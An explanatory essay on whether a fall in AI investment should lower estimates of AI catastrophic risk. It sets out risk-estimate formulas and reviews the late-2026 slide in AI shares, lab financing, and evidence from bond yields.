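# Whether an AI investment bust should lower estimates of AI catastrophic risk

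## What counts as an AI investment bust, and what a risk estimate is made of

An AI investment bust is a sharp and lasting fall in AI companies' valuations, in the financing available to them, or in their spending on chips, data centers and power. A bust would matter outside finance because advanced AI is expensive to build. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, and companies are borrowing a growing share of it.

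Many people who work on AI safety estimate catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They disagree about how a bust should affect that estimate. Some expect the risk to fall because companies with less money would build dangerous systems later, or perhaps never. Others expect little change or think a bust could increase the risk. The fall in AI shares that began in October 2026 gave the dispute some urgency. People disagree partly because they use the word "bust" for quite different events.

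### Four kinds of downturn

A valuation crash is a large fall in the market price of AI-related companies. In a financing squeeze, those companies can raise equity or debt only on much worse terms, or not at all. A capital spending cut is a reduction in what they actually spend on chips, data centers and power. A slowdown in capability is a drop in the rate at which AI systems become able to do harder things. Each of these can cause the next, but any of them can also happen without the next one following.

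Suppose investors had expected a chipmaker's profits to grow tenfold and now expect them to triple, so its share price halves. The company has the same cash and orders as the week before, because shareholders trade with one another and the lower price takes no money from the company. If lenders still lend to it on the same terms, this is a valuation crash without a financing squeeze. A firm that funds itself by selling new shares is worse off, because at half the price it must sell twice as many to raise the same sum.

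Financing can tighten without changing how much companies spend on AI. Suppose banks double the interest they charge neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually buy them with debt. A neocloud with signed contracts and two years of cash would still finish its data center. A hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Oracle) would still pay for its own with profits from its other businesses.

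How long that can last depends on how far the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow exceeds their capital spending, and the margin is shrinking. According to a June 2026 item in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their combined capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would need reserves or outside money to sustain their spending. In an August case study of Anthropic for the same series, Campbell Hutcheson still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Compute here means the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models.

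A cut in capital spending mostly affects later years. If a hyperscaler cancels a data center due to open in 2028, its existing chips keep running, and its customers may train the same models in 2027 as they would have anyway. A commenter on a newsletter post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that a cut might take a couple of years to have any effect, by which time new advances might have drawn investors back.

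Capability can also stall while money is plentiful, if researchers run short of data or ideas. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes an OECD scenario in which progress has stalled by 2030. This could happen because of a large drop in AI investment, diminishing returns from bigger training runs, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. A stall can also cause an investment bust, if customers buy less than investors had hoped and investors then withdraw their money.

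### From investors' money to capability

AI developers get money from shareholders, lenders and paying customers. This money pays for chips, buildings and electricity, though other companies often own the chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. If a hyperscaler cut its spending, these developers would therefore get smaller or more expensive rental contracts.

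The developers of the strongest models are usually called frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most resources probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If total compute stopped growing, the labs could therefore still expand for a while by renting capacity that other users gave up, provided they could pay. Their demand for compute is large. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

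*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses. The first is serving customers, which engineers call inference. The second is capability research, which includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. The third is safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had total expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference.

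Final training runs, the long computations that produce released models, are a small part of AI spending. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at around $5 billion in 2024 and found that only about a tenth of it went to these runs. Most of the rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The figures are old, and OpenAI has since grown many times over, but the split matters in a bust because a lab short of money can choose what to cut. It could protect its next big training run and cut the experiments, or the reverse.

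Compute then increases capability by allowing larger training runs and by supporting the experiments behind algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods that get more capability from the same compute. Capability can rise even when training compute falls. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. They expect that if companies sharply cut investment, further gains would depend more on algorithmic progress. This would only partly help a lab with a shrinking budget, because the experiments also need chips.

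Gan writes the last link as an equation:

speed of capability gains = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it gives to capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. If ε is one half, a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F) is the research productivity of a model at capability level F. In Gan's scenario it rises with F, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. These values are assumptions for a scenario and nobody has measured them directly, but the form of the equation is still useful. Suppose a squeeze leaves a lab with 20 percent less compute than it had planned. If the lab raises the research share from 50 to 62.5 percent by taking compute away from serving customers, x × K is the same as planned and research does not slow. But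 the lab then has less to sell, and so less revenue to rent chips the following year.

### The sum behind a risk estimate

An AI forecaster's timelines are a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. A forecaster might put 10 percent on the next two years, 30 percent on the five after that, and the rest on later dates or never. To estimate risk, the forecaster also needs the probability that things go badly once such AI exists. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, combines the chance that someone creates superhuman AI with the chance that a catastrophe follows.

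The second part need not be the same for every arrival date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for instance, has it decline gradually as safety work advances. Nor does it depend on the date alone, since the same system might be far more dangerous in the middle of a war. Putting this together gives

R = Σ p(t) × c(t, k)

where p(t) is the probability that dangerous AI first arrives in period t, c(t, k) is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then under conditions k, and the sum runs over all periods.

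Adding up the risk from every period gives total risk. Adding it up only through a given year gives approximately the risk by that date, because a catastrophe may come some time after the arrival that causes it. These two measures are easy to confuse when discussing a bust. Suppose a forecaster thinks dangerous AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50 percent chance of arriving in the decade after, with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe whenever it arrives. She would put the risk by 2030 at 10 percent and the total risk at 20 percent. If a bust then persuades her that the chance of arrival is only 20 percent by 2030 and 80 percent in the following decade, her estimate of the risk by 2030 drops to 4 percent, but her estimate of total risk stays at 20 percent.

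In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the same point about technology in general. If the future holds a series of dangerous experiments, each with a fixed chance of disaster, changing only their dates does not change the total probability of catastrophe. Stagnation lowers that probability if it is deep enough to prevent the later experiments altogether. A bust that delays AI systems therefore reduces total risk only if the systems are safer for arriving later, or if some never arrive.

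The formula treats arrival as a single moment. Several economists instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Gan splits the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month the model stays in use. Step hazard comes from training a model stronger than any before it, and it depends on the size of the capability gain, however long that gain takes. Spreading the same gains over more months therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive safety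 research is. The timing of a bust therefore matters, because a delay adds exposure to dangerous systems only once they are in use.

### Three routes, and the simple argument

A bust can change the risk estimate by providing evidence about the technology, delaying dangerous AI, or changing the conditions under which it arrives.

In autumn 2025, effective altruists discussed online whether a burst bubble should change anyone's mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One participant distinguished finance as an indicator of AGI from finance as an input to it. If share prices fall because customers find that AI agents fail at the jobs they were bought for, a forecaster has learned something about the technology and may expect AGI to take longer, even if no lab loses money. If prices fall because a central bank raises interest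 rates, she has learned almost nothing about AI, but labs may struggle to pay for chips, which may delay dangerous AI.

Both routes work through p(t), so a forecaster can easily count the same news twice. Suppose a disappointing new model sets off the bust. The forecaster should lengthen her timelines because of the model, and she could have done so before anyone sold shares. The selling itself adds little further evidence, though it may delay progress if it leaves the labs with less money.

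Changed conditions can alter c(t, k) even when the arrival date stays the same. A lab in financial trouble might cut its safety team first. A bust might also leave fewer competitors, who might race less frantically or become desperate. McAleese lists war and a hardware overhang among the conditions that could raise the risk from AI. An overhang is unused potential, in chips or in methods, that allows a sudden jump in capability once a constraint on development is lifted.

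The usual argument for lowering the estimate is that a bust would slow AI progress, and slower progress is safer. The full argument, with its premises, is as follows.

1. A bust leaves AI developers with less money than they would otherwise have had.
2. With less money they use less compute, capability grows more slowly, and dangerous AI arrives later.
3. Dangerous AI that arrives later is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because researchers and governments have had longer to prepare.
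4. The bust does not worsen the conditions of arrival by enough to cancel that gain.

Therefore a bust lowers total risk. Someone who cares only about risk by a fixed date, say 2030, needs little beyond the first two premises, because their estimate excludes arrivals delayed past that date.

The claim that later is safer has prominent supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that come with it. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that he wants development to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than the one year it might take on the current path. But Larsen was describing a slowdown that people choose and plan, through "carefully reasoned interventions". If a bust slowed development,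 it would do so at a time nobody chose and while budgets were falling everywhere, quite possibly including those for safety. The fourth premise has to cover that difference, and people who make the simple argument often leave it out.

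## The fall in AI shares since October 2026

The fall in AI shares in late 2026 is a first test of whether a bust leaves AI developers short of money. On December 4, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted heavily towards technology companies, closed 12 percent below its October record. Chipmakers' shares had fallen much further, and bond investors doubted that one of the most indebted data center companies would repay them. Yet in the same weeks Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised more money than any company ever had in a stock market listing.

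### Two months of selling

The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,599.79 on October 6. The head of the chipmaker AMD had just told investors that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was nearing $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

The first sign of trouble was a rise in the bond yields of CoreWeave, a neocloud. A chart of the yields spread on social media in mid-October. According to Investing News Network (2026), the fall in CoreWeave's shares and bonds then contributed to a worldwide sell-off in AI stocks, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Shares in SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia with memory chips, also fell late in October. The November losses reported in *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses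 loom* (The Korea Times, 2026) imply that the Nasdaq ended October roughly 8 percent below its record.

On November 6, Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq had lost 5.5 percent in a day, its largest fall in 19 months, and was more than 10 percent below its record. Good results from CoreWeave set off a short rally on November 11.

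Investors hoped that Anthropic's listing on November 19 would turn the market around. The company sold its shares at $83, and they reached $115.10 on the first day, briefly valuing it at more than $2 trillion. By the next evening they had fallen to $88.91, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. That day, Friday, November 20, was the worst of the worst week. The Nasdaq lost 5.3 percent on the day and 10 percent over the week, according to the closing table in Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026), though some accounts conflate the two figures.

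On Monday Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had resigned earlier in the month. Nvidia rose 31 percent and the Nasdaq 6.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The selling resumed the next day. On Wednesday, November 25, the Nasdaq fell more than 4 percent at one point, and the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20 percent below its record close. Investors then bought at the lower prices, and the day's final loss was about half a percent, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 ease, but off lows of the day* (2026).

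Shares then recovered, until news broke that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below the October 6 record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 27,600 | – |
| November 13 | 25,136 | 8.9% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| November 23 | 24,090 | 12.7% |
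| November 25 | about 23,600 | 14.5% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

Even after the OpenAI news, then, the index was 7 percent above its level of two weeks earlier.

### Chipmakers, hyperscalers and neoclouds

The Nasdaq also contains many companies that have little to do with AI, so it understates the fall in AI shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, was more than 43 percent below its record during trading on November 25 (CNA 2026). It recovered most of that day's loss and probably closed about 40 percent below the record. That record dates from June, so part of the fall came before October. Nvidia was worth roughly half its October value on November 20. Ten days later it was still about 37 percent below its high, and on December 4 it fell another 8 percent.

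Among the hyperscalers, Alphabet fell on November 25 to about 35 percent below its midyear price. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, hit its lowest price in more than three years on December 4. It lost 9.5 percent that day, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius lost 12.2 and 11.5 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

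The bond market matters more for the labs' access to computing power, because neoclouds build with borrowed money. A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer would earn at today's price if the borrower paid in full, so it rises when the price falls. CNA reported that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 percent on November 25. US government bonds yielded about 5 percent, so investors wanted some 13 points more to hold CoreWeave's debt. Bond traders use a rule of thumb to turn such a gap into odds:

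yearly chance of default ≈ extra yield ÷ share of the money lost in a default

If lenders expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the extra yield would correspond to about a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, since part of the extra yield rewards investors for taking a risk.

The price of insurance against default also rose, reaching records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. These records mean different things, because each is relative only to the company's own past, and Alphabet has been a very safe borrower.

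CoreWeave can still borrow, but it told investors in November that it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. On November 30 its banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta, and they expected it to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's other debt. The lenders are in effect relying on Meta to pay. A neocloud whose customers are young companies with large losses can offer lenders less security.

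### OpenAI's revenue

All of these companies are building for OpenAI, so its revenue affects them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The Journal's unnamed sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

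In late September, however, Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a November interview that the company ended the third quarter, on September 30, with close to $50 billion. Both figures describe about the same date, so growth or decline cannot explain the gap. The Axios figure also conflicts with the missed target. If $50 billion is nearly 20 percent short, the target was about $62 billion, and $70 billion would have been well above it.

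The two reports may have counted different things. OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage, so the figure is not what the company earned in a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that startups calculate such figures in different ways, some by projecting a full year's revenue from a single good month or even a day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. Until someone explains the $70 billion, the lower figure is better to use because a named executive has vouched for it.

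Two flat months after a summer of fast growth are weak evidence about the long run, but they matter to companies that borrowed on the assumption that OpenAI would keep growing quickly.

### The causes people named

Almost every account mentioned interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September for the first time in over three years, and NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* explains that this makes borrowing more expensive for companies that need billions for data centers. But rates alone do not explain the timing, because long-term rates fell slightly while AI shares were falling. The yield on ten-year government bonds was at least 5.28 percent throughout October 6, the day of the record, and 5.02 percent on December 4. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates further, which may have hurt shares more than the current level of rates did. CoreWeave's main problem,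 though, was the extra return that lenders demanded from it in particular.

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow had turned negative this year for most US hyperscalers, meaning that their capital spending had overtaken their operating cash flow. The ECB also cited forecasts that the biggest US technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

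Some of the debt does not appear on the companies' balance sheets. The ECB warned that AI debt is opaque, and that the companies make it more so by committing to buy from one another and owning stakes in one another, Daily Sabah reported. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in its customers and lends them money, and they buy its chips. If a customer failed, Nvidia could lose a buyer, a loan and an investment at once.

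Politics added to the worries. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections in early November after promising to regulate AI more tightly and slow the building of data centers, which are unpopular with voters. Steve Sosnick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, told the news agency AFP that the elections "really turned the tide". The timing of the index's fall only partly supports this. The index had already lost about 8 percent by the end of October. The one-day plunge that Radar Digital reported on November 6 came within days of the vote, but by November 13 the index was only slightly below its level at the end of October. Its worst week came later, after other events had followed the elections.

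One of them was the turmoil at Nvidia. Huang resigned amid a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent, and US regulators were reportedly looking into the company's accounts. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent in the week to November 20. When the board brought Huang back the following Monday, they recovered the whole loss in a day, while the Nasdaq recovered only about 58 percent of its own. Nvidia's troubles therefore seem to explain a good part of that week's fall, but they cannot explain the fall in October. They continued into December, when senators questioned Huang about the diversion of chips and Nvidia was reportedly about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

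The last common explanation is that investors doubted the returns on AI spending because they had not yet seen profits that would justify it. Some shares fell even after good news, which fits this explanation. The server maker HPE raised its revenue outlook, and its shares fell 16 percent the same day. Dell's shares also fell after it raised its forecasts for the third time in a year, but they had more than doubled during the year, so some holders may simply have been taking profits.

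For most of this time, AI companies' business results were good. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The large cloud companies reported continued growth in late October, and the ECB conceded that their earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. Anthropic's shares, which at one point traded 11 percent below their offer price, were 45 percent above it by December 3. Until the OpenAI report, very little of the bad news concerned demand for AI.

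### A burst bubble or dearer money

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, offers a test of whether a fall in share prices counts as a crash. The three economists searched US industry returns from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had risen by at least 100 percent in two years, both outright and relative to the market. They counted a crash if the industry's shares fell by 40 percent or more at some point in the following two years.

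Of the 40 booms in the study, 21 ended in a crash. Larger booms were more likely to crash. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percent crashed about one time in five, and one that had beaten it by 150 percent crashed about four times in five. Average returns after a boom were still not unusually low, because gains from the booms that continued offset losses from those that crashed.

By this standard the Nasdaq has not crashed. Its worst close was 18 percent below the record, less than half the required fall. An index of chipmakers crossed the threshold during trading on November 25 and closed near it. That comparison is only approximate, because the index covers selected chip companies rather than the whole industry and the definition also requires the earlier boom. This assessment, made in December 2026, comes about two months into the episode, and a fall that reached 40 percent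 in 2027 would still count.

Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks a bubble has probably burst. He notes that at the end of September the value of all US shares, relative to the country's annual output, was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble. AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Faster growth, or a larger share of national income going to profits, could in principle justify such prices. But he argues that today's leading companies would also have to keep those profits, which he doubts because Chinese models that anyone can download offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost.

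Krugman warns that the dot-com bust began with a fall about as large as the present one, then paused before a bigger plunge. If the ratio returned to its 2019 level, shareholders would lose about $25 trillion. He also says he is less sure than he was about the housing bubble twenty years ago, because AI is a radically new technology. His ratio shows that shares were expensive by historical standards, but it cannot settle whether the future will resemble that history, which the optimists dispute.

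Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that the same fall reflects investors' concerns about how companies finance AI. His evidence is that chip companies reported no unexpectedly bad earnings in the worst week, while borrowing had become more expensive and the industry had gone from spending its profits to spending borrowed money. On this view, investors still expect AI to succeed but will pay less for a share in it. He even sees an advantage, because companies that must justify each data center will waste less. He admits that this benefit will last only while the trouble is confined to share prices, and he expects much deeper damage if lenders lose confidence too.

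Croucher's account fits October and November better than Krugman's does, since the trouble began with a neocloud's debt while its customers were still buying. But Croucher wrote it on November 23, before the news about OpenAI. Stalled sales at one of the industry's largest customers are a demand problem, even if a single weak model turns out to be the cause. The two views also overlap. Krugman's main doubt is about who will profit from AI, and he could be right about that even if the technology does everything its supporters hope.

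### Which downturns have happened

A valuation crash has happened, at least among chipmakers and in the everyday sense of a large fall. A financing squeeze has also begun, but it is uneven. It is clear at CoreWeave. In Malaysia, banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips days after the US began requiring export licenses for such chips, so the market may have had little to do with the pause. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion in its listing during the sell-off according to the Journal, or $91 billion according to AFP.

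The market reports do not show a cut in capital spending. Some investors would welcome one, and Nvidia has said it will be more selective about helping customers pay for data centers, but its latest sales show that companies are still buying chips at a record pace. There is also no sign of a general slowdown in capability gains. Users were disappointed with GPT-6.2, but they liked OpenAI's GPT-6 in September and Google's new Neon model in late November.

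The premise about money is most doubtful for OpenAI. It has cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it asked for, and Forlini reports that it is still struggling to raise the $20 billion it now wants. Even so, the round values it at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has more than $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate. But its spending will probably rise, because it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualized revenue. OpenAI can therefore get through a few bad months in the markets, but it cannot meet those commitments without much faster sales growth or much more outside funding.

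## What falling prices say about the future of AI

By December 2026 chipmakers' shares had crashed, while the labs still had most of the money they needed. Even if the labs lose no funding and build everything they had planned, a forecaster might take the crash as evidence that AI will progress more slowly than she had thought, and so lower her estimate of catastrophic risk. Whether she should depends largely on why prices fell.

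### What goes into a share price

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value it by estimating those profits and discounting them, which means counting a dollar in ten years as worth less than a dollar today. For an AI company this gives roughly

price = Σ (V × s) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where V is the value that customers get from AI in year t, s is the fraction of that value the company keeps as profit, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand. The sum runs over all future years. A fall in V, a fall in s or a rise in r will each lower the price, but only V has much to do with what AI can do.

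Suppose customers gain $100 billion a year from AI and a company keeps 10 percent of that, or $10 billion. Its models then improve so much that customers gain $200 billion, but its rivals' models improve too, and competition cuts its share to 3 percent. Its profit drops to $6 billion, so the company is worth less even though the technology is twice as valuable.

A higher discount rate can lower prices as much as a lower profit forecast can. If profits grow by 6 percent a year forever, the formula simplifies to next year's profit divided by (r − 6 percent), where r is the discount rate. Investors who demand a 9 percent return will pay 33 times next year's profit, and investors who demand 10 percent will pay 25 times. That one-point increase lowers the price by a quarter, even if profit forecasts stay the same. Prices fall most for companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many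 AI companies.

Something like this happened in the week to November 13, 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.86 to 5.15 percent, according to STL.News' *Is the Bond Market Warning of a Stock Market Crash?* (2026). Chip companies lost more than $650 billion of market value in the last two days of that week, and HeadTopics' *Wall Street Chip Stocks Plunge As Bond Yields Spike* attributed the loss mainly to the rise in yields.

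Even V is only a rough guide to capability, because it also depends on how quickly businesses reorganize their work, whether they trust AI agents with customer data, and what they can legally automate. An AI system might be able to do a job years before many employers use it for that job.

### Price wars and fear of regulation

Krugman's doubts about AI companies are mostly about profits. He argues that investors valued the hyperscalers as if each would become another Microsoft and earn huge profits for decades, when they may turn out like WorldCom, which raised investors' hopes and then went bankrupt. If the cheap Chinese models he points to ruin the companies that sell better ones, the crash would mean that many developers can build strong models and sell them cheaply, which is bad news for anyone who hoped that a few careful labs would keep control of the technology. It would not be evidence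 that capability has plateaued.

A forecaster can try to tell a price war from a plateau by looking at usage. In a price war customers use more AI and pay less for each task, whereas in a plateau they find fewer new uses for it. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 is consistent with either, since customers who disliked its latest model could have moved to a competitor.

Share prices can also fall because investors fear regulation, even when AI is becoming more capable. Suppose the heads of several labs announce that their models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, and ask governments to slow development. Investors sell because they expect rules that will delay profits, so share prices fall on news that AI is more capable than people had assumed. The rules might well delay dangerous AI if governments adopt them, but the forecaster should judge that from the politics,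 because the share price adds little information.

Investors' worries in early November 2026 included tighter rules and permits for data centers, which Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, linked to that week's selling. Voters disliked data centers for reasons that had little to do with how capable the models were, so even this drop in prices was weak evidence either way about the technology.

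### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Share prices reflect many things besides whether investors expect AI to transform the world, so some economists have looked for a price that depends more directly on that expectation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. It argues that real interest rates should rise today if investors expect either that AI will do what its developers want and the world economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year, or that AI will drive humanity extinct.

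People save less if they expect to be rich later, because an extra dollar will mean little to them then. They also save less if they expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers must offer a higher return to persuade anyone to lend. Economists express this with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of death + γ × growth in consumption

The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 percent a year, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If nobody worries about extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. It would be 31 percent if growth were 30 percent, or 13 percent with 2 percent growth and a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction.

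Real investors would be unsure, so the effect would be smaller but still visible. If they think there is an even chance that money will be worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be either dead or too rich to care, they will pay half as much for a bond that repays then. That adds about 2.3 percentage points to its annual yield.

Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. The bond data contain few independent observations, because 20-year periods overlap and the series go back only to the 1980s or 1990s. None of these economies has grown at close to 30 percent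 a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low real interest rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same kind of argument. It argued that the 30-year real rate in May 2023, 1.6 percent, was far too low for a world about to build AGI.

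Chow and colleagues thought share prices were much less useful for this purpose. Fast growth would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the rate at which investors discount them, which could outweigh the higher profits. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices. AI shares could therefore fall because investors had come to expect transformative AI sooner.

One objection to the claim about interest rates, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as cures for diseases that are now fatal, they may save to afford them. The economist Caleb Maresca objects that people do not all benefit equally. In his model, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year,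 but the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero because shareholders get richer while people who depend on wages fear losing them and buy safe bonds.

### Bond yields around model releases

If investors expect AI to change the economy, bond yields should move when they learn about its progress. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It measures how US government bond yields changed from up to 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and corrects statistically for releases that came close together.

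Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, based on releases in 2023 and 2024, also found declines.

Many things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated how often such a decline would occur by chance by repeating the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. After allowing for the many bonds they had tested, chance would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in the 30-day window. A separate test, which shifted the bond data relative to the release dates, gave 8 and 15 percent. This is reasonable evidence of a real decline in the shorter window, but weak evidence of one in the longer window.

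They also checked whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of progress. They used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, and looked at whether its median date for general AI moved earlier or later around the release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The clear declines in yields came around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, and in the shorter window the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 percent. Yields changed little around the other 13.

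Chow and colleagues predicted the opposite direction. In the simplest economic model, the average release would have lowered investors' expectations of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. It is hard to see why evidence of faster AI progress would lead investors to lower either estimate, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the numbers surprisingly large.

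They consider several other explanations. Maresca's account would fit, since good news for AI companies may be bad news for workers who hold bonds. The gains may also go mainly to wealthy households, which save more of their money and so accept lower interest rates when they lend. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the cost of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

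*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If investors had treated every release only as news about how close transformative AI was, yields should have moved in the same direction in both cases. Investors may care at least as much about who will profit.

Andrews and Farboodi also found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around model releases than around random dates, apart from a few days early in the window. Perhaps investors had already guessed what the new models could do. Still, if releases that moved the Metaculus forecasts had no clear effect on Nvidia's shares, a fall in those shares is poor evidence that the forecasts should change.

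### Rising yields in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, someone who accepted the interest-rate argument could have read the market as a warning. Ten-year yields had risen for seven months to their highest level in more than two decades, and AI shares were falling. Forecasters had also become more alarmed, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). In early November the research organization METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines by five months.

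But the yields that reached a two-decade high were nominal, and so included compensation for inflation, while Chow and colleagues' argument concerns real yields. Etzioni (2026), in *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation*, put the real yield on inflation-linked US bonds at about 2 percent at the end of May. That was only about 0.4 percentage points above the 30-year real yield in May 2023, though the two figures may be for bonds of different maturities. If AI explained the whole difference over 30 years, investors' estimate of the chance that the bond's repayment would be worthless to them would have risen by about 11 percentage points. That would be a large increase, but far short of a general expectation that AI will transform the world by 2028.

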